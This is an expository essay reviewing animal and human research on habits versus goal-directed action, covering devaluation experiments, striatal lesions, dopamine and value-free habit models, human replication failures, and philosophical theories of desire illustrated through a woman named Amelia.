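Watson and colleagues report that animals that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, another finding that practice alone can't explain. One proposal is that by choosing between the actions, the animal keeps experiencing the relation between each action and its food. This raises doubt about how far the laboratory results apply to Amelia, who forms habits in a kitchen full of alternatives.

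A recent experiment kept the schedule the same and varied only the amount of practice. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, held the heads of 27 mice still in front of two levers, one of which delivered a chocolate or vanilla drink. Holding the head still should eventually let researchers follow the same neurons under a microscope as a habit forms. The mice first had to make 50 presses in an hour on two consecutive days. They then spent one day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds, and either two or seven days on one averaging 30 seconds.

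Each mouse was tested twice, once after 45 minutes of free access to the flavor it had been working for and once after the same access to the other flavor. Each test lasted ten minutes, without the drink or the tones that had accompanied it. Mice with two days on the final schedule pressed much less after filling up on their own flavor, while mice with seven days pressed about equally in both tests.

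Manusky and colleagues then reversed the contingency. The drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. The mice with less training pressed less and got more to drink. The mice with five extra days of training kept pressing, and still pressed more in a test the next day, so the extra training had left them failing both criteria.

### Two parts of the striatum

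Different parts of the dorsal striatum support the two kinds of control. In a 2004 experiment cited by Watson and colleagues, Henry Yin and his colleagues damaged the dorsolateral striatum, toward the outer side, and gave the rats training that makes healthy rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The damaged rats pressed less once they no longer wanted the food. In 2005, the team found the opposite after damaging the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the midline. These rats kept pressing for unwanted food after training that leaves healthy rats sensitive to its value.

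The result from the dorsolateral striatum is more informative than the one from the dorsomedial striatum. A rat might ignore devaluation out of habit, but it might also be confused, have failed to learn what the lever does, or be trying things out because the food has stopped coming. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum could therefore make a rat confused rather than habitual. Watson and colleagues also stress that this test identifies habit by the absence of an effect, and small experiments often miss real effects. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum makes a rat more responsive to the value of its food, which neither confusion nor a small sample easily explains.

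Yin's lesions were permanent, so they couldn't show whether rats need the dorsolateral striatum only to form a habit or also to carry it out. Manusky and colleagues tested this in 39 mice, some of which carried a gene that let a drug quiet neurons in that area. The mice without the gene were also part of the group of 27. All 39 received the drug only before the tests, so the area worked normally during training. After longer training, mice without the gene ignored devaluation, while mice with it pressed less for the flavor they had just filled up on and also pressed less when pressing delayed the drink. The evidence for the second effect was much stronger. For devaluation, silencing had a larger effect after longer training, but this difference only just reached significance (*p* = 0.048).

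The mice got no drink during the devaluation test, so they must have kept some knowledge of what the lever delivered and how much they wanted it. With practice, their desire had stopped controlling the action but had not disappeared, much as people with frontal damage can remember an instruction they no longer follow.

Watson and colleagues list similar divisions in other areas. In the rat's medial prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic area supports goal-directed control and the neighboring infralimbic area supports habit. Two parts of the amygdala divide in a similar way. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) also contributes, since monkeys with damage there have trouble acting on a food's new value. A single mouse can switch between the two kinds of control. In 2013, Christina Gremel and Rui Costa trained mice to press the same lever for the same pellets on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval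 schedule in another. The mice were goal-directed in the first setting and habitual in the second.

### A stored value or a stored movement

Devaluation shows that a habit doesn't depend on the current value of its result, but it may depend on an old value. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes an account in which an animal estimates the average reward for each action from experience and stores the estimates in something like a look-up table. Researchers call this model-free learning, because the animal needs no model of what leads to what. It can update each estimate with a reward prediction error, as in the standard account of dopamine. If a rat's estimate for pressing a lever is 1, it stays at 1 while pellets make the rat sick somewhere else, so the rat still presses when it returns to the lever. The estimate falls only when the rat presses again and finds the result disappointing.

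On the other account, a habit contains no value at all. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned this older idea into a computer model in *Habits without values* (2019). In their model, an animal strengthens an action in a given situation simply by doing it there:

*H*(new) = *H* + *α*(*a* − *H*)

Here *H* is the strength of the habit, *a* is 1 if the animal takes the action and 0 if it does something else, and *α* sets how fast habits change. The equation doesn't include reward, so a press that earns nothing strengthens the habit as much as a press that earns a pellet. The policy learning that Hayden and Niv describe can also leave an animal without a stored value for each action, but in that case reward still determines which tendencies grow.

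Suppose *H* starts at 0 and *α* is 0.01. The first press raises *H* to 0.01 and the second to 0.0199. As a simple way to see what devaluation would do, suppose also that a rat presses whenever *H* plus the current value of pressing is above zero, and that illness has changed that value from 0.8 to −0.8:

| Presses so far | Habit strength *H* | *H* plus value after devaluation | Does the rat press? |
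|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.70 | No |
| 100 | 0.63 | −0.17 | No |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.19 | Yes |

With these numbers, the rule reproduces what Adams found after 100 and 500 presses, though other numbers would put the change earlier or later.

In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which the animal relies less on values as its habits grow stronger. In one simulation, action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did, and after 1,000 trials the odds reversed. The goal-directed part of the model soon learned that B was better, but the habit kept favoring A until the model had been choosing B consistently for some time. Because the habit learns from everything the animal does, including its deliberate choices, any action the animal chooses often enough in pursuit of a goal can become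 a habit.

Both accounts explain why overtrained rats ignore devaluation, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Miller and colleagues point out that animals and people tend to repeat their previous choices whatever feedback they get, which a value-free habit would explain. They also note that model-free values appear mostly in brain areas that support goal-directed action, not in those that support habit. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* that repetition strengthened people's habits largely regardless of value.

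### Dopamine that reinforces repetition

The value-free rule would need a signal for *a* − *H*, the difference between what the animal does and how strongly it tended to do it. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that fits. The mice heard mostly high or mostly low tones, which indicated whether to go left or right for water. In the ventral striatum, dopamine tracked the reward. In the tail of the striatum, at the rear, dopamine rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded hemisphere but hardly responded to reward.

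This movement signal shrank as the mice learned, which the rule predicts. If the habit of going left at a low tone has a strength of 0.2, going left produces an error of 0.8, but at a strength of 0.9 the error is 0.1. The signal was also smaller when the mouse had just made the same response to the same sound, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. An unexpectedly large or small drink did not significantly change the signal.

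Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to release dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain, on trials when the sound called for a movement to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice chose that opposite side more often. The light didn't bias the choice on the trial when it came on, so the later bias was learned. The mice also didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received the light. The dopamine had strengthened an action, but as far as the researchers could tell, it hadn't made anything more attractive.

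Such a system can't learn which actions are rewarded. When Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a learner with only this signal, it kept choosing at random because it repeated whatever it had done before. Adding the signal to reward learning made the simulated animal learn faster. In mice, silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but it began to bias their choices consistently once they were getting more than about 65 percent right.

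The link to lever-pressing habits is less certain. Greenstreet and colleagues studied the tail of the striatum, whereas the lesion and silencing experiments targeted the dorsolateral striatum. When Greenstreet and colleagues recorded from the rear of the dorsolateral striatum, just in front of the tail, they found dopamine responses to reward, which fit the stored-value account better. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, so some of the region's signals do depend on whether an event is good or bad. Some habits may depend on old values and others on repetition alone.

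### Habits and the four tests

Suppose Amelia's reach for the juice has become a value-free habit with a strength of 0.99. That strength might be explicit, since it could change while her other habits stayed the same, and changing it would change how often she reached. But at most it stands for reaching when that glass is in view, not for juice or how much Amelia wants it.

The habit's strength is a poor representation of her desire. If she drinks juice until she is sick of it, the strength is still 0.99, so nobody could tell from it how much she wants juice now. It also isn't general, because it is tied to the situation in which she practiced. It fails the test of use as well, because increasing it would make her reach for juice more often, as a stronger desire would, but she would reach even when she was sick of juice, and she would be no more likely to order it at a café.

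A stored value comes closer, because it at least measures worth. But it records how rewarding reaching has been in the past, without identifying the reward as juice.

Until someone devalues the juice, either one could be mistaken for a desire. Amelia practiced reaching for juice because she wanted it, so her habits will tend to be strongest for the things she has wanted most. A measure of habit strength might therefore predict her choices very well. Value signals in monkeys that have made the same choices thousands of times might likewise be habit strengths. The OFC signals that weakened for grape juice as monkeys drank their fill are unlikely to be, but that experiment couldn't test the offer value cells.

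## Do people keep acting when they no longer want the result?

People usually stop an action once they no longer want its result, if they have time to think. After enough practice, rats keep pressing a lever for food they now reject, but psychologists have struggled to produce the same effect in people. In humans, the effects of practice appear mainly when people must respond quickly or are in a familiar place.

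### Three days of pressing for snacks

The best-known success came from Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues in 2009. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed one key for M&M's when they saw one abstract image and another key for corn chips when they saw a different one. A snack became available every ten seconds on average, and the next press won it. After training, the participants ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. The images then reappeared, but pressing won nothing. People who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were full of, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. Activity in the rear of the putamen, the likely human counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum in rats, had also increased during training.

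The study was small, with 16 people trained for one day and 15 for three. Using larger groups, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to produce habits through practice:

| What people did | How the researchers devalued one result | Participants | Less practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks | Disconnected the electrodes on one wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
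| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | Removed one earpiece | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| Pressed keys to win coins | Announced that some coins now cost points | 43 | 32 trials per image | 160 trials |
| Pressed keys for M&M's and corn chips | Fed people one snack until they were full of it | 64 | One day | Three days |
| Pressed keys for M&M's and popcorn | Fed people one snack until they were full of it | 51 | One day | Three days |

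In the shock experiment, people's responses for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percent on average, and those for the other wrist by only 2 percent. The amount of practice made no significant difference. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials seemed slightly less sensitive to devaluation than people with 4, but people with 96 did not, so a habit that grows with practice probably doesn't explain the difference. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* likewise reports that five times as much training in a single session had no effect.

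The experiments with snacks are the closest to Tricomi's. In the one with corn chips, people trained for three days had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, and people trained for one day 1,897 times. Both groups still pressed less for the snack they were full of. De Wit and colleagues had calculated that 16 people were enough to detect an effect as large as Tricomi's, so small samples are unlikely to explain the failures to reproduce it, although the experiments could have missed a much weaker effect.

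*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* acknowledges that people sometimes responded for the devalued result in all five experiments, especially the two with snacks. Those responses might have been habits, but they didn't become more common with practice.

### A habit after one day?

Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration*, repeated Tricomi's experiment outside the scanner with 306 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and Israel. They registered their main analysis in advance. Three days of training had no more effect than one at any laboratory. On average, both groups pressed less for the snack they had just eaten.

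The averages hid large differences between people. Pool and colleagues gave each person a score for how much devaluation had changed their pressing:

score = (*V*after − *V*before) − (*D*after − *D*before)

Here *V* is the rate of pressing for the snack the person could still enjoy, and *D* is the rate for the devalued one. Suppose someone presses 3 times a second for each snack during training. If she later presses 3 times a second for the snack she still enjoys and once a second for the devalued one, her score is 2. If she keeps pressing 3 times a second for both, her score is 0, as expected if she were acting on habit.

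A statistical model divided the participants into 94 people who had adjusted their pressing and 212 who had adjusted it little or not at all. This second group made up 68 percent of the people trained for one day and 71 percent of those trained for three. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that most people have one after a single day, so further training can add little.

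Pool and colleagues also looked at questionnaires that 199 of the participants had completed. Longer training seemed to produce habits in people with little anxiety and worry, while people with more anxiety seemed to act habitually after one day of training. Anxious people may avoid studies that use scanners, and the researchers thought this might explain why Tricomi had found an effect of longer training and later researchers had not.

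However, the scanner does not seem to be the explanation. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, tested 123 people in a scanner, expecting that its stress, noise and strangeness might encourage habits. They found no effect of longer training. Most participants adjusted little to devaluation, whether they had trained for one day or three.

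### When gold starts to cost money

A score near zero is evidence of a habit only if the person no longer wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat what they won, so someone full of corn chips might still have wanted some for the evening, just as Amelia might buy a carton of juice for tomorrow after drinking three glasses. Others might have pressed out of boredom, or because they thought a high total would count as doing well. Some might also have stopped eating before they were full because they didn't want to look greedy.

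There is some evidence that people plan ahead in this way. Lee Hogarth and Henry Chase let smokers smoke until they wanted no more, but the smokers kept responding for cigarettes, knowing they would soon want another. Other experiments have found that devaluation works less well when people can take their winnings home.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, therefore replaced the snacks with money. They tested 123 students and excluded 16 who had not learned which image went with which reward. Of the rest, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Pressing the right key sometimes won a diamond or a gold bar, which were worth the same amount. After training, each student read that one of these treasures would now reduce their earnings. The students rated how pleasant they found each treasure, then saw the images again in a short test where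 pressing won nothing.

The students pressed much less for the treasure that now cost money, and the effect did not differ significantly between the one-day and three-day groups. The statistical evidence that training made no difference was weak, but the results gave no sign that it created habits. The researchers had predicted that all the students would fall into a single goal-directed group, but the model again split them into two. This time 71 students had clearly adjusted and 36 had adjusted less, though most of those 36 had also cut back somewhat. The share who had clearly adjusted was 56 percent in the one-day group and 77 percent in the three-day group, the reverse of what a growing habit would produce.

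The students who cut back least also tended to rate the devalued treasure as more pleasant, perhaps because some of them had misunderstood the message. The correlation between the ratings and the change in pressing was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalyzed the two earlier studies and found similar correlations, 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. In those studies, how much people cut back depended on how much less they liked the particular snack they had eaten, and not on how much less hungry they had become.

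They also found that the score can be misleadingly low for people who press slowly. Suppose a student presses once every five seconds for each treasure. If she then stops pressing for gold and keeps pressing for diamonds as before, her score is only 0.2. The model may classify her as insensitive to devaluation, although she has done what a goal-directed person should do. It misclassified some students in the experiment this way.

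These results make it doubtful that most people form a habit in one day, but they don't fully explain why people kept pressing for snacks. With a correlation of 0.32, the ratings account for only about a tenth of the differences between people, although a single rating is a crude measure of desire. The researchers found these correlations in analyses they had not planned. They also changed both the reward and the method of devaluation, without testing a group that ate snacks as before. Telling people that gold now costs money may encourage them to think about what they are doing in a way that a full stomach does not.

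An experiment on stress suggests something similar. Researchers had reported that people under stress kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. When Eike Buabang and colleagues made the food taste bad instead, people rejected it whether or not they were stressed.

### When responding prevents the reward

Contingency degradation avoids the problem of devaluation because the reward stays as desirable as before. Molinero and colleagues used it in three preregistered experiments. Students saw one shape at a time and could press a key once a second to win coins. They practiced with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for 6. In the test, coins came more often if the students did not press.

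The table gives the percentage of seconds in which people pressed, first in training and then in the test:

| Participants | Less practiced shape | More practiced shape |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88, then 36 | 90, then 38 |
| 57 | 88, then 63 | 92, then 62 |
| 147 | 91, then 38 | 91, then 40 |

Four times as much practice made almost no difference. In the first experiment, the researchers saw a hint of a difference when they looked only at each person's first test. They ran the third experiment with many more people, largely to check this, and did not see it again.

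Many people kept pressing in the test, but they tended to be the ones who still thought pressing produced coins. If so, their actions were goal-directed but based on a false belief. In terms of Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria, desire and belief, some people who seemed to act out of habit in the snack experiments may still have had the desire, and some in the coin experiments still had the belief.

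### Half a second to respond

The tests described so far mostly gave people plenty of time and required them only to stop doing something. Habits are easier to detect when people have to make a different response quickly. Robert Hardwick and colleagues showed this in a 2019 experiment, described by Molinero and colleagues. People learned which response to make to each of four symbols, in either one session or four days. The researchers then changed the correct response for two of the symbols. When people had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, those who had trained for four days made the old response more often than those who had trained for one session. When they had more time, the amount of training made no difference.

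The people in this experiment wanted to respond correctly throughout, so it shows that practice can override a person's current aim, but not that people act for results they no longer want. David Luque and colleagues came closer to testing this by devaluing the result. After three days of training, people generally chose the right response, but under time pressure they took longer to switch away from a response they had practiced more. This delay disappeared when they had four seconds to respond. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar pattern when people switched between two sets of learned responses. Extra practice biased responses made within about half a second to a second, but had little effect on those made after about two and a half seconds.

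The kind of response may matter as well as the time. Yue Du and Adrian Haith found that people form habits more easily about which movement to make than about whether to move at all. If Amelia's family swapped the places of the juice and the water, she might reach to the wrong side before she noticed. But if she didn't want a drink, she might have little trouble keeping her hands on the table.

Another approach is to count how often people slip and respond for something worthless. In de Wit and colleagues' experiment with coins, each image appeared for one second, and people had to press only for valuable coins. This slips-of-action test has become popular in research on addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder because people with these conditions slip more. But practicing a response five times as much did not produce more slips, so a slip may often reflect weak control at that moment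 rather than a strong habit. Brain scans suggest that both contribute. People with stronger connections between the caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did better on the test, while people with stronger connections between the rear of the putamen and the premotor cortex did worse.

### Stale popcorn at the movies

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that habits outside the laboratory take weeks or months to form, in familiar places and with practice spread over time. In most experiments, by contrast, participants practice in long sessions in an unfamiliar room, where they have little choice but to respond. The researchers instead let people win rewards through a phone app whenever they liked, and report that longer training then produced habits.

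David Neal, Wendy Wood and their colleagues tested habits that people already had. In a 2011 study, they gave moviegoers free popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who didn't usually eat popcorn at the movies ate less if theirs was stale. People who usually had popcorn there ate about the same amount whether it was fresh or stale, although they disliked the stale popcorn too. The surroundings seemed to matter, because even people with a strong popcorn habit ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh when they watched music videos in a meeting room.

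This is a more striking failure to stop than pressing a key for a snack that never comes, since people tasted the bad popcorn with every mouthful. But the researchers didn't create the habits, and people who always eat popcorn at the movies may differ from others in what they want, such as something to chew during a film even if it tastes bad. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. When moviegoers had to eat with their nondominant hand, even those with a strong habit ate less stale popcorn than fresh. Using the other hand interrupts a practiced movement but shouldn't make anyone dislike stale popcorn more.

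### Repeating mistakes

A habit-like process may also affect people's behavior long before they have had days of practice. In *A habit and working memory model*, Collins (2025) analyzed seven data sets from 594 people. In most of the experiments, people learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each of several pictures. With two pictures, they soon made few mistakes because they could keep the answers in working memory, which holds a little information briefly. They learned more gradually when there were six pictures. Researchers usually explain this slower learning by stored values, which fall after a mistake.

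People's mistakes did not fit that explanation. Suppose someone has wrongly pressed the left key for a triangle twice and has never tried the middle one. If she chooses by stored values, her next mistake should be more likely to be the middle key than the left. When there were few pictures, people avoided their old mistakes in this way. But in four of the five data sets that included six pictures, people learning six were about as likely to repeat their more frequent mistake as to make the other one. In two data sets, they came to favor their old mistakes late in learning.

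The model that fitted best combined working memory with a slow process that strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person presses, right or wrong. The slow process would never do better than chance by itself. But if memory leads someone to press the correct key 60 percent of the time and each of the other two 20 percent, the link to the correct key will at first grow three times as fast as the other links. She will seem to be learning from reward, although the slow process strengthens the links whether or not she is rewarded.

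This is close to the value-free habits that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed, and it suggests that some apparent evidence for stored values in people comes from memory and repetition. But Collins inferred the process by comparing how well different models fitted the data, and the experiments never made the reward less desirable. The process also doesn't easily explain why people kept pressing keys for snacks after they had eaten their fill. It had the most influence when people had too much to remember, whereas the snack experiments used only two keys and the screen showed which one to press.

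### Hidden habits or remaining desires

The experiments with time pressure are good evidence that people form habits and usually override them if they have a second or two. Habit is therefore a less likely explanation for the persistent pressing in the snack experiments, where people had 20 seconds or more with each image. It seems more likely that many of them still wanted the snack or had some other reason to press.

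Brain activity provides some evidence against the conclusion that people who keep acting after devaluation simply still want the reward. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen* reports that activity in the rear of the putamen during training predicted who would later ignore devaluation, both in healthy adults and in psychiatric patients. Continued wanting doesn't obviously explain why activity in this region, which is associated with habits, differed before the reward was devalued. However, people who wanted the reward more might have pressed harder or faster during training, which could explain the difference because the putamen also helps control movement. Gera and colleagues looked for changes in the putamen that would predict individual habits and found none.

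People may also keep following a habit because they have little reason to stop. Pressing a key for unwanted corn chips does them almost no harm, but pressing for devalued gold reduces their earnings. More students might therefore have stopped in the money experiment because the prospect of losing money made them suppress a real habit, rather than because the devaluation was more effective. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' results fit either explanation.

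A simple addition to the snack experiment could help separate habit from wanting the snack for later. After the test, the researchers could offer people a choice between a few cents and the snack they had been pressing for, which they could eat then or take home. People who pressed because they wanted corn chips for the evening should take the chips, while those who pressed only out of habit should take the money.

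## Does habitual behavior express desire, and must a desire be explicitly represented?

While the kettle boils, Amelia picks up her phone and puts it down a few seconds later. She isn't expecting a message and doesn't want to read anything. An experiment like the ones with unwanted snacks could show that her reach didn't depend on wanting anything on the phone. But whether she wanted to pick it up anyway depends on what a desire is, so the experiment couldn't answer that question.

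### A disposition to act

The simplest version of the theory that a desire is a disposition to act implies that Amelia wants to pick up her phone, because she is disposed to do it. But this version counts too many things as desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would also imply that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version in which a person desires something only if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva, 2021) allows perceptions and memories to take the place of beliefs, so that a dog can have desires too.

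In the improved version, whether Amelia wants the phone depends on what she would do if her usual movement didn't work. Suppose her daughter has put the phone in a drawer. If Amelia searches for it and opens the drawer, she probably wants it. If she reaches for the phone only when she sees it on the counter, and otherwise never thinks of it, she doesn't want it. A value-free habit, which links one movement to one situation, would produce the second behavior.

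The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a harder case in 1993. He imagined being in a state that made him turn on a radio whenever he saw that it was off, though he didn't want to hear music, news, or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this "radioman" acts on his beliefs. He will enter a room if he thinks it has radios inside, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives. He therefore meets the improved definition, unlike someone with a rigid phone habit, yet it seems odd to say that he wants to turn on radios.

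Smithies and Weiss argue that Radioman has no desire to turn on radios. In their view, a person has a reason to do something only if she could rationally conclude, by reflecting, that she has one. However long Radioman reflects, he finds nothing to be said for turning on radios. He can learn about his disposition only by watching what he does, and the fact that he tends to do something doesn't count in favor of doing it. Desires give people reasons, so his state is not a desire. They think it has no tendency to make him feel attracted to turning on radios.

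The philosopher Michael Smith, quoted on the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018), replied that radioman has an urge, and that whether he acts on it depends partly on whether he has stronger dispositions against it. Defenders of Smith's view can also deny that every desire gives a reason. People have pointless urges, such as wanting to pop every bubble in a sheet of bubble wrap, and we ordinarily call these desires. But popping bubbles is mildly pleasant, and radioman gets no such pleasure from turning on radios, so our intuitions about ordinary urges may not apply to him.

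Other philosophers think radioman lacks a desire because he sees nothing good in what he does. Lauria and Deonna attribute this view to Graham Oddie, who holds that to desire something is to have it appear good to you, and to Daniel Friedrich, who describes desire as a feeling of need. Pineda-Oliva objects that a desire usually ends once the person believes it has been satisfied, but the thing desired can still seem good afterward. Someone who has asked the boss for a raise no longer wants to ask, though asking may still seem to have been a good idea.

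On these views, Amelia doesn't want to pick up her phone if she feels no attraction to it and sees nothing good in it. But if standing idle makes her restless, she may want a distraction, even though she wants nothing in particular on the phone.

### A state inside or a pattern outside

On a representational theory, whether Amelia acted on a desire depends on what caused her to reach for the phone. The theory holds that a desire is an inner state that stands for what a person wants and combines with her beliefs to produce action. In Fodor's version, which is the most demanding, these states are inner sentences. Amelia acted on a desire to hear from her daughter only if a state that stood for hearing from her daughter helped to move her hand. If the sight of the phone triggered the movement without the help of such a state, she was not acting on that desire, even if she had it.

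For Dennett, a system has desires if treating it as having them predicts its behavior well, so there is no need to look inside it for them. To make such a prediction, we work out what a rational agent in the system's situation ought to believe and want, then expect the system to act accordingly (*True Believers*, 1981). The strategy works for people and chess computers, and to a lesser extent for clams and thermostats. *True Believers* calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, though one that an observer can detect only by using this strategy, so Dennett doesn't conclude that desires are useful fictions. Dennett's *Real Patterns* also discusses the reality of the patterns this strategy detects.

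If Amelia wants news, we would expect her to read any messages she finds and leave the phone alone when she knows its battery is dead. If she keeps picking it up anyway, the simple rule that she picks up the phone whenever she is idle predicts her behavior better than a desire for news does. Dennett calls a similar strategy the design stance, in which we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without asking what it wants. But reaching for a dead phone once wouldn't show that Amelia lacks a desire for news, because Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and then allows for lapses.

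### Treating something as a reward

Schroeder proposed the reward theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They count a thing as a reward, and so as desired, if representing it helps produce the brain's learning signal, which they identify with dopamine. Pober repeats their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer, in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024). Juan steps back as his partner approaches, and his partner smiles. If the smile triggers a learning signal in Juan's brain, he wanted it, probably as a sign of the approval he wants for its own sake. On this view, desires typically lead to action and pleasure, but neither is part of what a desire is.

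On this theory, Amelia's habit of picking up the phone is not itself a desire. Schroeder's main objection to the disposition theory, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, was that habits and intentions also move people to act. What Amelia wants depends on what her reward system would treat as a reward. If a message from her daughter would produce a learning signal, she wants to hear from her daughter, though that desire may have played no part in her reaching for the phone this time.

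One objection, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory a creature could desire sunny days just by learning in the right way, even if it didn't enjoy them, didn't mind clouds and wasn't disposed to do anything about the weather. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that scientists sometimes discover surprising things about familiar kinds, as chemists did about water. That reply works only if the reward system underlies most of what we call desires.

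Because the appeal of food changes with appetite, Schroeder classifies the desire for food as a means to keeping blood sugar and other bodily levels near their set points. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. The reviewer also notes that dopamine signals respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that about 14 percent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant stimuli. These findings make it doubtful that the signal identifies only the things people want.

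Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. The system tracks both the reward a person is receiving and the reward she can expect. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the first. Pober describes Homer, who remembers loving a candy bar as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth waters, and he finds it much too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Homer did not want the candy bar, because it turned out not to be a reward. They could say that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the candy bar would provide it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that he wanted the candy bar and it disappointed him.

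The timing also favors Pober's view, because a desire has to make someone act before she gets what she wants, whereas the response to a received reward comes afterward. He therefore proposes that to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this idea because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Pober replies that a desire and a prediction can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and differ only in what the person should do with them if it rains.

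The two versions can disagree about Amelia's phone. If years of good news have taught her reward system to expect a reward when she sees the phone, but most of what arrives now bores her, the original theory implies that she doesn't want what the phone brings, while Pober's implies that she does, even if she sincerely denies it. If reaching for the phone has become a value-free habit and the phone no longer raises any expectation of reward, she doesn't want what it brings on either version.

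### Do habits have hidden goals?

Some psychologists think that every habit serves a goal. In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (2020), Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argue that habits respond to changes in how valuable a result is and how likely the action is to produce it. They say habits respond slowly because people pay less attention to the consequences of routine actions, and that a habit that outlasts its original goal has probably become attached to another one. For example, someone who started checking her phone for messages may now do it to relieve boredom.

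Habits that defeat a person's plans are harder to explain this way. *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* (Neuroskeptic, 2020) discusses a driver who sets out for the shops and ends up at work. Kruglanski and Szumowska argue that a familiar situation can activate a goal, such as reaching the usual destination, which overrides the goal the driver has in mind. Neuroskeptic doubts that this explanation predicts anything different from the view that the situation triggers the habit directly.

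Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, argue that no experiment could refute the claim that every habit has a goal, because however many goals researchers rule out, someone can always suggest another. They hold that a familiar context brings the practiced response to mind directly. A habit can still be "goal aligned", meaning it helps bring about something the person wants. Someone who habitually fastens her seat belt is safer for it, but she doesn't need to activate a goal of being safe each time.

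Their evidence includes a study of Facebook users, whose habits resemble Amelia's. People who posted occasionally posted more often after receiving more likes and reactions, but frequent posters did not. When Facebook changed its layout in 2008, frequent posters posted less and occasional posters posted more. Wood and colleagues infer that rewards guided the occasional posters while familiar cues guided the frequent ones. However, frequent posters may already have been posting as much as they wanted to. If so, extra likes would have had little effect even if their posting was goal-directed.

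An experiment with carrots avoids this problem by creating the habit in the laboratory. Hungry people learned to choose carrots when they saw an abstract image. Later they could choose M&M's instead. Those with more training were more likely to keep choosing carrots when the image was on the screen than when it was absent. The image had no obvious connection to wanting carrots, though it might have reminded people of the aim they adopted during training.

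Wood and colleagues also reanalyzed three experiments by Jan De Houwer's group, in which people had switched to new responses as soon as the old ones stopped earning points. De Houwer's group had concluded that goals guided the responses. Wood and colleagues found that people were slower on the items meant to produce habits, by about 200 milliseconds at first in their statistical model, and that the gap closed over 36 trials. They think the delay arose because people had to suppress an old response before making the new one. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer's group replied that the reanalysis was misleading and that a finer-grained analysis supported their original conclusion.

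It may be impossible to test whether every habit has some goal, but a proposed goal for a particular habit can be tested. Kruglanski's own earlier theory implies that people can pursue a goal by different means, as someone who wants comfort might eat pizza, fried chicken or pie. If Amelia reaches for her phone to check for messages, she should stop when a laptop on the counter already shows that she has none. If she does it to relieve boredom, a magazine should sometimes take the phone's place. If neither the laptop nor a magazine makes any difference, but moving the phone to another shelf ends the habit, the better explanation is that the familiar scene triggers the reaching directly.

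### Where a habit came from and whether she wants it

Much of the disagreement about habits and desires comes from confusing three claims: that a habit is a desire, that it was formed to serve one, and that the person endorses it because of one. Suppose Amelia began checking her phone when her daughter first walked home from school alone, because she wanted to know that her daughter was safe. That habit was formed to serve a desire. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* describes this as a normal way for a habit to begin, and says that the context alone can later bring the response to mind. If Amelia still reaches for her phone when her daughter is sitting across the table, the desire that produced the habit doesn't explain why she reaches for it now.

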